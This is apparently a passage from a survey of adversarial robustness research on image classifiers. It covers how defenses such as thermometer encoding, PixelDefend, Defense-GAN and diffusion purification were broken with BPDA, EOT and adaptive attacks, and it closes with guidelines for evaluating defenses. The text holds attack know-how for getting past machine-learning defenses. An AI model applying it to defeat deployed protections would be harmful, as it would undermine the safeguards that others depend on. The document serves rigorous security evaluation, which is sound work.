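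The experiment shows where the robustness comes from, but it does not break the defense under the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows only the distribution of the random values. A perturbation fitted to one set of values may fail with another. Liu and colleagues say it could be realistic to assume the attacker knows the exact values if the attacker learned the seed of the system's random number generator.

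#### Errors in the attacks, and in counting successes

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in all previous implementations of exact gradients for these defenses. Some drew too few EOT samples because standard attack software processed them one at a time. Rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some defenses repeatedly use the original image while cleaning it, and earlier code left out the gradient along that path. Kassis and colleagues corrected these faults and used up to 128 EOT samples on CIFAR-10.

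They also object to the common practice of purifying the final image once and recording whether the classifier gets it right. Suppose an altered image fools the system in 30% of purifications. A single purification will usually record the attack as a failure, while an evaluator who purifies the image many times and counts any error will probably record a success.

| Rule for counting the attack as successful | Chance of success |
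|---|---|
| One purification, wrong label | 30% |
| Ten purifications, at least one wrong label | 97% |
| Majority vote of 11 purifications, wrong label | 8% |

The right rule depends on how the defender uses the system. Spammers can resubmit a message many times, so the second row fits them. *DiffBreak* recommends the majority vote as a better defense. *Stochastic Security* (2020) likewise treats the average over many runs as the real classifier, and notes that an attacker who checks too few runs may declare success too early.

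When Kassis and colleagues accounted for repeated submissions, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Part of the drop from Lee and Kim's 46.84% comes from this stricter rule, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But Kassis and colleagues also report that AutoAttack with their corrected gradients did significantly better than earlier attacks under the old one-purification rule, so faulty gradients had weakened the earlier attacks.

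Majority voting restored some robustness. The attack designed to defeat it used smooth perturbations spread over neighboring pixels, a method adapted from attacks on image watermarks. These perturbations were not held to a fixed distance, so this result concerns a different threat model from DiffPure's original claim.

Kassis and colleagues argue that diffusion purification rests on a mistaken idea, that the diffusion model will pull any image back toward natural ones. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker with an accurate gradient through the whole system can make it produce an image that the classifier mislabels. Kassis and colleagues found that plain gradient attacks did better than several attacks designed specifically for these defenses, including *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss at intermediate steps to disturb the purification.

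#### The cost of a good test

Lee and Kim's attack took 200 steps with 20 samples each, which is 4,000 purifications per image and about two million for their 512 test images. With 128 samples per step, the same 200 steps would take more than 13 million purifications for those images.

These computing demands still affect what researchers test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) evaluates a diffusion defense with BPDA and EOT because backpropagating through the purification would take too much computation. It leaves one rival defense out of the adaptive test because each run of that defense needs three diffusion passes. On images, BPDA gave DiffPure a robust accuracy about 35 points higher than Lee and Kim's best attack did. The gap may differ for audio, but a designer could check by running a full-gradient attack on even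 a few dozen recordings.

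## The retest of nine defenses from ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used these techniques on defenses that had just passed peer review at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In a talk on the results, they counted 13 defense papers there. They retested the nine that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. They left out the defenses with proofs and Tramèr and colleagues' work on ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box robustness.

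### How the retest worked

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under the threat model its designers had chosen, so no designer could object that the attacker had exceeded it. They rebuilt the defenses and reproduced the original claims with the original, weaker attacks before trying their own. Without that check, low accuracy under the new attacks might only have meant that they had rebuilt a defense badly.

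If the designers claimed robustness on both MNIST and a harder dataset, Athalye and colleagues attacked only the version for the harder one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the full test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 random images, and the attack had to make the network output a randomly chosen target label. They required a target because ImageNet has many similar classes, and they did not think that making a network confuse a German shepherd with a Doberman would mean much.

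The first version of their paper reported that seven of eight defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The final version reports the same seven out of nine, because it adds cascade adversarial training, a defense by Na and colleagues that held up.

Athalye and colleagues also revised their result for Defense-GAN, one of the seven. In the first version of the paper, they listed its accuracy as 0%, which applied to an idealized form of the defense, and claimed success against all seven. In the final version, they listed 55%, measured on the defense as it runs in practice, and claimed to have circumvented six defenses completely and one partially.

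### The nine defenses and their results

Two of the nine defenses, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and cascade adversarial training, change only how the network learns. The other seven add something that operates when the network classifies an image:

- Thermometer encoding converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros.
- Guo and colleagues' input transformations alter the image first, for example by compressing it.
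- Random resizing and padding changes the image's size and position.
- Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off some of the network's units.
- PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replace the image with a similar one chosen with the help of a generative model.
- Ma and colleagues' detector uses a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

| Defense | Dataset | Budget in the retest | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after the retest |
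|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 80% | 30% |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | – | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 32.8% | 0% |
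| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 45.8% | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues quote no claimed accuracy for the two defenses marked with a dash. Some of the claimed accuracies were measured under a different budget from the retest. The 32.8%, for example, comes from a slightly larger budget, and Defense-GAN's designers set no limit on the changes. Athalye and colleagues also give two different L2 budgets for the input transformations, 0.005 in their table and 0.05 in their text.

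### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that their method raised accuracy on adversarial examples for four datasets, including CIFAR-10. The method encodes a pixel's brightness as a string of bits. With ten evenly spaced thresholds, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They meant the encoding to stop networks from behaving linearly, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linear behavior for adversarial examples.

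Ordinary gradient descent does not work on strings of ones and zeros, so Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack, LS-PGA, to search over the encoded values. It cut the encoded network's accuracy to 50%. They then used seven steps of LS-PGA to make examples for adversarial training, and accuracy under LS-PGA rose to 80%.

LS-PGA was a weak attack that missed adversarial examples BPDA could find, so testing with it made the defense look more robust than it was. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015, about the same as a network with no defense. The other network was trained on LS-PGA examples, which left it vulnerable to a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues confirmed its reported accuracy of 80% under LS-PGA but reduced it to 30% with their own attack.

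That is 17 points below the 47% that adversarial training alone kept in the same retest. Adding the encoding therefore made the defense worse, but a reader who saw only the 80% would have concluded that it had greatly improved on adversarial training. The lower accuracy on transferred examples in Buckman and colleagues' own results was a warning.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each ImageNet picture from 299 pixels per side to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331-pixel frame and filled the rest with zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defense needs no retraining.

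They tested three attackers. The first did not know about the random step and attacked the original network, much like Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker. The second knew about it and designed its attack against one fixed pattern. The third designed its attack against 21 fixed patterns at once. The results below are for Inception-v3, which Athalye and colleagues also used. DeepFool, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

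| Attack | Planned against the original network | Planned against 1 pattern | Planned against 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The claimed 32.8% accuracy therefore comes from a one-step attack, which lowered accuracy more than two iterative attacks did. Xie and colleagues also tested each attack on the 21 patterns used to create it. Carlini and Wagner's attack left only 0.6% accuracy on those patterns, compared with 62.9% on random ones, so its changes were fitted to the 21 patterns. The one-step attack left 30.4% on the 21 patterns, nearly as much as on random ones. Its changes carried over well to new patterns but were too weak to fool the network more often on either set.

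Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who plans for every pattern, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible" because fooling 12,528 patterns at the same time would take extremely long and might not converge. With EOT, however, an attacker only has to draw a few new patterns at each step. Xie and colleagues' own results also suggested that planning for many patterns could work, since going from one pattern to 21 had already lowered accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack by more than 34 points.

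Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% using EOT and a budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabeled the image in all ten random draws.

A version of the defense had also come second among 107 entries in a public competition, where it faced 156 attacks. The organizers ran every defense on the same altered images, so none of those images was tailored to random resizing and padding. The ranking shows that the defense did well against attackers who had not planned for it.

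Two of the other broken defenses also relied on randomness. Dhillon and colleagues had tested stochastic activation pruning only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten random gradients per step and fixed a numerical fault, which reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Guo and colleagues had tried white-box attacks on their input transformations. The attacks failed, which they attributed to the attacker's lack of access to the random choices. Athalye and colleagues broke the defense without that access, using EOT against random cropping, BPDA against compression and reduced color depth, and both together against the two most complex transformations.

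### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues argued that a model of natural images assigns low probability to most adversarial examples. Their defense, PixelDefend, uses such a model, PixelCNN, to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the input, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The search is greedy, meaning it chooses each pixel's value in turn instead of comparing whole images.

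Song and colleagues tried various attacks, classifiers and budgets, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They ruled out a joint attack on the purifier and classifier because differentiating through the purifier's whole search would take a lot of computation and the gradients would vanish. Both difficulties are real, but they apply only to an attacker who needs the exact gradient.

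Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the substitute for the purifier. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 95% on ordinary images to 9%. The identity was a reasonable substitute because Song and colleagues had restricted PixelDefend to returning an image close to its input.

Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues replaced the original defense's PixelCNN with a newer model, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available. Their 9% result is therefore for a close variant of the original defense, although the change of image model seems unlikely to explain a drop of 37 points.

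### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. Given an input $x$, it searches for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$. It repeats the search from several random starting points. The defense did not work well on CIFAR-10, so the retest used MNIST.

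Unlike Song and colleagues, Samangouei and colleagues tried to differentiate through the search. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with no limit on the changes, and it fooled the most vulnerable version of the defense 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that differentiating through the search had broken the gradients.

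They first used reparameterization, searching only among the generator's outputs, and found an adversarial example for every image, each in under a minute. The average distortion was 46% higher than for an undefended network.

This attack would have worked against a perfect search, but the real search moves the images enough to spoil it. Athalye and colleagues so used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time, leaving the defense with 55% accuracy. The L2 limit was about 0.005 on their scale, or roughly 4 as an ordinary distance between MNIST images. Fooling an undefended network took an average distance of only 1.45, so Defense-GAN made this attack harder.

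The remaining 55% might reflect real robustness, or it might remain because the identity is a poor substitute for this search, since Defense-GAN does not have to return an image near its input. If the search protects the network because it is imperfect, improving the search could weaken the defense. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues suggested Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for other researchers because they had only partly broken it.

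### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues' detector looks at how an image's nearest neighbors are spaced. It takes a batch of natural images and measures their distances from the suspect image, using values from the network's inner layers. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbor, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\log r_k(x) - \log r_i(x)\right)}$$

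With $k = 2$, the score is about 2.9 if the nearest neighbor is half as far away as the second. It rises to about 19 if the nearest is 90% as far away, so a high score means the neighbors are all at nearly the same distance. Ma and colleagues found higher scores for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, and they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the scores at each layer.

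They also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high LID to Carlini and Wagner's loss and placed no limit on the changes to the image. They reported a success rate of 0%. Athalye and colleagues traced this to the gradient of the penalty, which accounts for the distances to the current $k$ neighbors but not for other images becoming neighbors as the image moves. The optimizer therefore ended up with images that the network classified correctly or the detector caught.

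Athalye and colleagues dropped the penalty and attacked the classifier as if there were no detector, but searched for high-confidence examples, in which the wrong label leads by a wide margin. Within a budget of 0.015, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the altered images as natural, compared with 98% of unaltered images, so it barely distinguished the two groups.

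The attacker who used full knowledge of the detector failed every time, but one who ignored it nearly always succeeded. An evaluator who tried only low-confidence examples and the attack with the penalty would have seen both fail and reported that the detector was strong. Athalye and colleagues suggest that high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples.

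The main table of their paper instead lists 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. This conflicts with the 2% at 0.015, because a larger budget should never leave a model more accurate. The 5% may count the classifier and detector together. If the attack fools the classifier 98% of the time and gets past the detector 97% of the time, it beats both about 95% of the time, which leaves 5% accuracy. That would account for the accuracy but not the budget, and the paper does not explain either. With either figure, the detector offered almost no protection.

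### Why adversarial training kept its claims

Mądry and colleagues' defense passed every check for obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not substantially lower its accuracy. They measured 47% accuracy under attack, slightly higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues had trained and tested their network with an iterative attack on the whole model, and the finished network has no extra component that would obstruct an attack.

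In cascade adversarial training, Na and colleagues trained one network, made adversarial examples for it with an iterative attack, and added those to the training data for a second network. The second network also trained on one-step examples, and an extra term in its loss kept its outputs for natural and altered images close together. They tested the defense with Carlini and Wagner's attack and reported that it kept little accuracy. Athalye and colleagues quote an accuracy of 16% at a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method at the same budget.

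Cascade adversarial training therefore passed the retest even though it proved less robust than thermometer encoding, which failed. The retest checked whether a defense's claimed robustness was accurate, so a modest claim based on a strong attack could pass.

Athalye and colleagues also noted two limits of adversarial training. Other researchers had found it difficult to use on ImageNet, and training only on L-infinity adversarial examples gives limited robustness to adversarial examples measured by other distance metrics.

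### Replies from the designers and open objections

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the defenses' designers, and their paper's footnotes record two replies. In one, Ma and colleagues said they had not intended LID as a defense. Athalye and colleagues accept this, but they included the LID paper because it presented LID as a detection method that is hard to evade and supported that with an adaptive attack that failed. The retest disproves the narrower claim that LID is hard to evade.

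The other reply concerned image quilting, an input transformation that rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues said it might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the quilting worked. For example, a defender could keep the collection of patches secret. This claim is weaker than robustness to a white-box attacker, and the retest does not address it.

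One objection that came up in the talk was that the retest had often broken the parts of a defense separately, though the designers had proposed using them together. Athalye and colleagues agreed, but replied that combining weak defenses rarely makes a strong one unless each covers a specific weakness in another.

Another objection was that Athalye and colleagues had usually not tested the defenses in combination with adversarial training, although four of the seven papers had proposed it. They answered that the combination is sometimes worse than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding. But the retest did not cover the version of random resizing and padding that Xie and colleagues recommended, which uses an adversarially trained network. The retest's 0% accuracy is for the version without that training. The recommended version kept 86.1% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's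 attack when the attack was optimized over 21 resizing and padding patterns. That figure comes from the same flawed kind of test and is probably much too high, but the retest does not show by how much.

### What nine papers can establish

Athalye and colleagues took every paper of one kind from one conference, so they could not have picked only the weakest defenses. Evaluation took up about half of most of the papers, according to the talk, so the designers had not neglected testing. The retest is therefore good evidence that serious effort and peer review were not enough to catch these errors in 2018.

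The retest is weak evidence of how often defenses fail in general. Even if the nine papers were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The sample was not random, because all nine papers came from one year and concerned image classifiers, and the retest excluded defenses with proofs.

Nine papers also cannot show which kind of defense works. Both defenses that survived used adversarial training, but their designers had also tested them with strong iterative attacks. Their claims may have held because of the training, the testing or both. The testing seems to have mattered, because thermometer encoding with adversarial training still lost 50 points when a better attack replaced LS-PGA.

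*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes successful attacks on thirteen more defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, even though the designers had tried to test their defenses with adaptive attacks.

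## What makes an attack adaptive, and how such attacks became the expected test

After the ICLR retest, Athalye and colleagues wrote that any paper proposing a defense must include an attempt at an adaptive attack. They defined an adaptive attack as one designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model.

Suppose a defense compresses each image, and the threat model allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. An adaptive attacker studies how the defense works, notices that compression has no useful gradient, and picks a substitute for the compression step in the backward pass. The attacker can use any algorithm and run it for as long as necessary, but must stay within the 8/255 limit.

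Carlini and colleagues took the word "adaptive" from computer security, where it describes an attacker who adjusts to what the defender has done. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, call an attacker who is unaware of the defense "static", while others use "non-adaptive", "oblivious" or "zero-knowledge". These terms are not fully interchangeable, because an attacker can know about a defense and still run an attack that ignores it.

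### White-box access, queries and online algorithms

An attacker with white-box access can adapt to a defense but may not do so. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) proposes HGD, a neural network that cleans an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The paper claims improved accuracy against white-box and black-box attacks. In its white-box test, however, the attacker had full access to the classifier but ignored the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that the HGD paper concedes that these attacks are oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's sense. Serban and colleagues count any preprocessing as part of the system under attack, so by their standard the attacker in the HGD test had white-box access to only part of it.

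An attack also isn't adaptive just because it adjusts to a model's answers, since its rules for adjusting can be the same for every defense. Lowd and Meek's spammer chose each test message based on how the filter had handled earlier ones. The Boundary Attack moves an image along the border between two labels and keeps only the steps that leave it mislabeled.

A gradient-free attack can fail against a randomized defense because the same image may get a different label each time. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that the best gradient-free attacks did poorly against such defenses. An attacker who knew about the randomness could adapt the attack by submitting each image several times and using the majority label.

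The theory of online algorithms uses the same words in another way. An online algorithm, such as one that decides which files to keep in fast memory, has to handle each request before it sees the next. To measure the worst case, theorists imagine an adversary who chooses the requests. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's code but not the results of its random choices, while an adaptive adversary learns those results along the way. The strongest kind also knows the random number generator, so randomness gives no protection against it.

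An attacker who uses EOT against a randomized classifier knows the defense and the probabilities of its random choices, but not the next draw. Machine-learning researchers call this attacker adaptive, although it has about the same knowledge as what researchers in online algorithms call an oblivious adversary. The meaning of "oblivious" also varies within machine learning. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses it in one place to mean black-box and in another to mean unaware of a detector.

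### Knowledge and effort

An attacker's knowledge of a defense and the work put into beating it can vary separately.

| | Standard attack, unchanged | Attack designed for this defense |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker lacks the defense's parameters | Makes adversarial examples for the undefended classifier and submits them | Trains a copy of the defense and designs an attack against the copy |
| Attacker has the defense's parameters | Runs PGD with default settings on the defended model | Works out what would stop PGD, then changes the loss, the gradient or the search |

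The attacks in the right-hand column are adaptive. A standard attack is not adaptive, even when the attacker has full access to the weights, but papers can easily present it as a strong test because of that access. The original tests of defensive distillation used standard attacks with full access.

Carlini and colleagues explain that running attacks with their default settings is not enough to test a new defense. Researchers developed existing attacks and their settings against existing defenses, so there is a good chance that the attacks will work badly against a new one.

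A successful standard attack is enough to disprove a defense's robustness claim. Athalye and Carlini broke HGD by running unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Whether that attack was adaptive depends partly on the definition. They had examined the defense and seen that the denoiser was differentiable and not random, so PGD needed no changes. Someone who ran the same code without examining the defense would have got the same result with no adaptation. Examining the defense matters when PGD fails, because only an attacker who has done so has grounds for saying that PGD should have worked.

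The effort a designer puts into a defense doesn't make the attacks used to test it adaptive. A designer might train a detector on some standard attacks and hold back others for the final test. In their talk on the retest, Athalye and colleagues warned that a "hold out" set is not an adaptive attack. Although the held-back attacks are new to the detector, nobody designed them to defeat it.

### Ensembles of weak defenses

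A June 2017 study by He and colleagues was among the first built around adaptive attackers. The researchers asked whether several weak defenses could be strong in combination. All their attackers had full knowledge of the model, and they called an attacker static if it ignored the defense and adaptive if it planned around it. For each dataset, they took 100 random test images, discarded any that the model already mislabeled, and looked for the smallest change to each remaining image that would beat the defense.

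One of the three combinations was feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues. It classifies the original image, a copy with fewer color levels and a blurred copy, and rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Xu and colleagues had reported that it told natural images from adversarial ones with 99.74% accuracy against two standard attacks, but Warren He and colleagues beat it on every image they tested.

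| Defense | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Mean L2 change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer color levels only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both kinds of squeezing, with rejection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the full system required 23% more change than its stronger component. On CIFAR-10 it seems to have required less, which is odd because an image that gets past the full system should normally fool the color-reduced copy too. The 0.945 for color reduction alone is probably too high. Reducing color levels removes the gradient, so He and colleagues optimized without that step and checked along the way whether the color-reduced image happened to fool the classifier.

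They also combined three of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner had tested, those by Gong, Metzen and Feinman, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The mean change an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see.

He and colleagues suggested that combining the detectors added little because examples transfer between them. Examples made to evade Gong's detector also evaded Feinman's 96% of the time, but Metzen's only 43%. Transfer therefore explains part of the result. The attack also optimized against all three detectors at once, so it did not need transfer.

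### MagNet and attackers with partial knowledge

MagNet's designers, Meng and Chen, assumed an attacker who knows that MagNet is in place and has the classifier's parameters but not the defense's. They did not claim white-box robustness. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce natural images. It rejects an image that an autoencoder reproduces badly, and otherwise passes the reconstruction to the classifier. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random.

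In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) kept to this threat model. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that would fool all of them. They made these copies stricter than the real system, rejecting 1% of natural images instead of 0.1%, so that an image the copies accepted would have some margin against the real system's threshold. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The mean L2 change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

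Carlini and Wagner asked designers of defenses to try adaptive white-box attacks before claiming robustness. They asked designers who claimed robustness only against attackers with partial knowledge to build adversarial examples on a copy of the defense instead of on an undefended model.

### Obscurity to an attack

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, gave the gap between a test result and real robustness a formal definition. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average loss when the attacker finds the worst allowed change to each image, and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the average loss under a particular attack $f$. Then

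$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, a model that has 75% accuracy under attack $f$ but would have 0% under the best possible attack has an obscurity of 0.75. Nobody can calculate $L$ for a large network, but any attack better than $f$ gives a lower bound on the obscurity.

Uesato and colleagues argued that an evaluator can often predict obscurity from a defense's design by asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. They predicted high obscurity for several defenses and low obscurity for adversarial training, then tested those predictions.

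For defenses with no usable gradient, they used an older optimization method called SPSA. It picks random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and estimates the gradient of the attacker's objective $J$ from its values on either side of the image:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+\delta v_i)-J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

Because the two points are a finite distance apart, the estimate can reflect changes that the true gradient does not show. In the earlier example of a defense that rounds pixels down to the nearest tenth, SPSA with $\delta = 0.05$ would compare 0.62 with 0.52 for a pixel at 0.57. The defense rounds these to 0.6 and 0.5, so the classifier's output can differ.

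| Defense | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | 75% | Under 10% | SPSA on the whole system |
| HGD (ImageNet, 2/255) | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet, 2/255) | 36% | About 1% | Gradient steps with new random draws |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet, 2/255) | 15% | 0% | SPSA on the whole system |
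| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

Uesato and colleagues reran the original types of attack under standard conditions, so the first column of accuracies differs somewhat from the published claims. They also used a faster, gradient-based version of PixelDefend. All their predictions held. Against adversarial training, SPSA was weaker than PGD and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

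They found the same pattern in a detector that uses PixelCNN to flag improbable images. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of natural images, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. When they added the image's improbability to the attack's loss, the detector caught none of the resulting examples.

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini tested the two defenses at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, that claimed white-box robustness. These were HGD and Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. Athalye and Carlini used the designers' own code and trained models, so faulty reconstruction could not explain the results. They also used a perturbation budget of 4/255, smaller than either paper had considered, and handled Pixel Deflection's replacement step with BPDA. Their attacks reduced both defenses to 0% accuracy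 on ImageNet, and targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time against Pixel Deflection and 100% against HGD.

HGD had won the public competition in which random resizing and padding came second, but its attackers did not know which defense they would face. Athalye and Carlini argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place, and that many earlier defenses could already stop attackers who ignored that possibility.

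### What the 2019 guidelines ask

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* collected this advice in one document. Its nine authors included Carlini and Athalye, as well as Mądry, whose defense had survived the retest, and Papernot, who had worked on defensive distillation. They call the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any defense paper, and they advise designers to identify the attacks that might defeat their defense and show that each one fails.

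Much of the document is about telling a failed attack from a badly run one. Among other checks, it asks designers to:

- Double the number of steps and confirm that the attack does not succeed more often. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one case needed a million.
- Switch off a defense's randomness by fixing one random choice. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.
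- Remove the parts of a defense that provide the robustness and attack what is left. If that still looks robust, something else is blocking the attack.
- Try any newly invented attack on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model built to be weak.
- Avoid testing only with the attack used in training, since the network may have learned to resist that attack alone.

Running many attacks adds little to a test if the attacks are similar. PGD and the basic iterative method, for example, differ only in whether the search starts from a random point. When designers compare a defense with earlier ones, they should use the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each earlier defense. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

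Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the checklist mindlessly. They describe its items as neither necessary nor sufficient, since a useless defense could pass them all, and some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry and colleagues', do not satisfy every item. This limits how reviewers can use the list, because they can easily check whether a paper reports 1,000 steps of PGD, but it is harder to judge whether the defense's designers really tried to break it.

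### Was adaptive testing expected by 2018?

Several prominent papers had asked for tests with adaptive attacks by then, but the demand came from a small group. Warren He and colleagues told designers in June 2017 to evaluate against attackers who know the defense. Carlini and Wagner repeated the request in November, and Athalye and colleagues called such evaluation a necessary part of any proposed defense in February 2018. Carlini co-authored all three papers, though Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions separately.

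Published defenses were slower to change. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. It cites the study of the ten detectors for the 2017 figure and the study of the ICLR defenses for the 2018 figure. The 2018 figure represents only three of nine defenses, so one more or fewer would change it by 11 percentage points.

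The count also depends on how much adaptation is required. In their ICLR 2018 papers, Buckman and colleagues and Xie and colleagues at least designed attacks for their own defenses, while Dhillon and colleagues did not. Athalye and colleagues describe all nine papers as claiming robustness to adaptive white-box attacks, so papers were making this claim before they consistently tested it.

Reviewers did not yet insist on adaptive tests either. CVPR accepted HGD even though its designers described their own attacks as "oblivious". Leading critics expected adaptive attacks by 2018, but the field as a whole did not. By 2020 adaptive testing had become normal practice, at least among defenses published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

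More defense designers also met the request for code. Four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses had complete source code available when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper. For all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, the code was public or the designers supplied it on request. The difference is large, although the thirteen were not a random sample.

### Counting the worst result for each image

An evaluator who runs several attacks has to combine their results. Suppose the test set has four images, attack A fools the model on images 1 and 2, and attack B fools it on image 3.

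| Image | Label under attack A | Label under attack B | Label under the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Many papers would report 50%, the accuracy under the most successful attack. But an attacker can run both attacks on every image and use whichever works, which leaves only image 4. Athalye and colleagues and the 2019 guidelines both recommend reporting this lower figure. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the model correctly labels image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the two figures are

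$$\min_{a}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} f(a(x)) = 0.50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\min_{a} f(a(x)) = 0.25$$

where $N$ is the number of images. The second can never be higher than the first. Carlini and colleagues say that the two are often close in practice, but the second also makes defenses easier to compare. Without it, one defense may look better against attack A and another against attack B, which says little if one of the attacks is weak.

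Checking the results for each image can also reveal a fault that averages hide. If A is a gradient attack and B is gradient-free, the averages look normal because A succeeds twice as often. But B found an adversarial example for image 3 that A missed, so A can be improved. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when a gradient attack is working properly.

If the defense is randomized, the evaluator should also retest the chosen image with new random draws, because the best of many attempts may have succeeded by chance.

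### When a defense changes after its test

An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular version of a defense. Suppose a designer builds a defense, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and finds that accuracy drops to 10%. The designer then adds a filter to block this attack, reruns the attack and measures 70% accuracy. The attack was adaptive for the first version, but it was not designed to get around the filter, so it is an oblivious attack on the second version. Reporting 70% as accuracy under an adaptive attack would be wrong.

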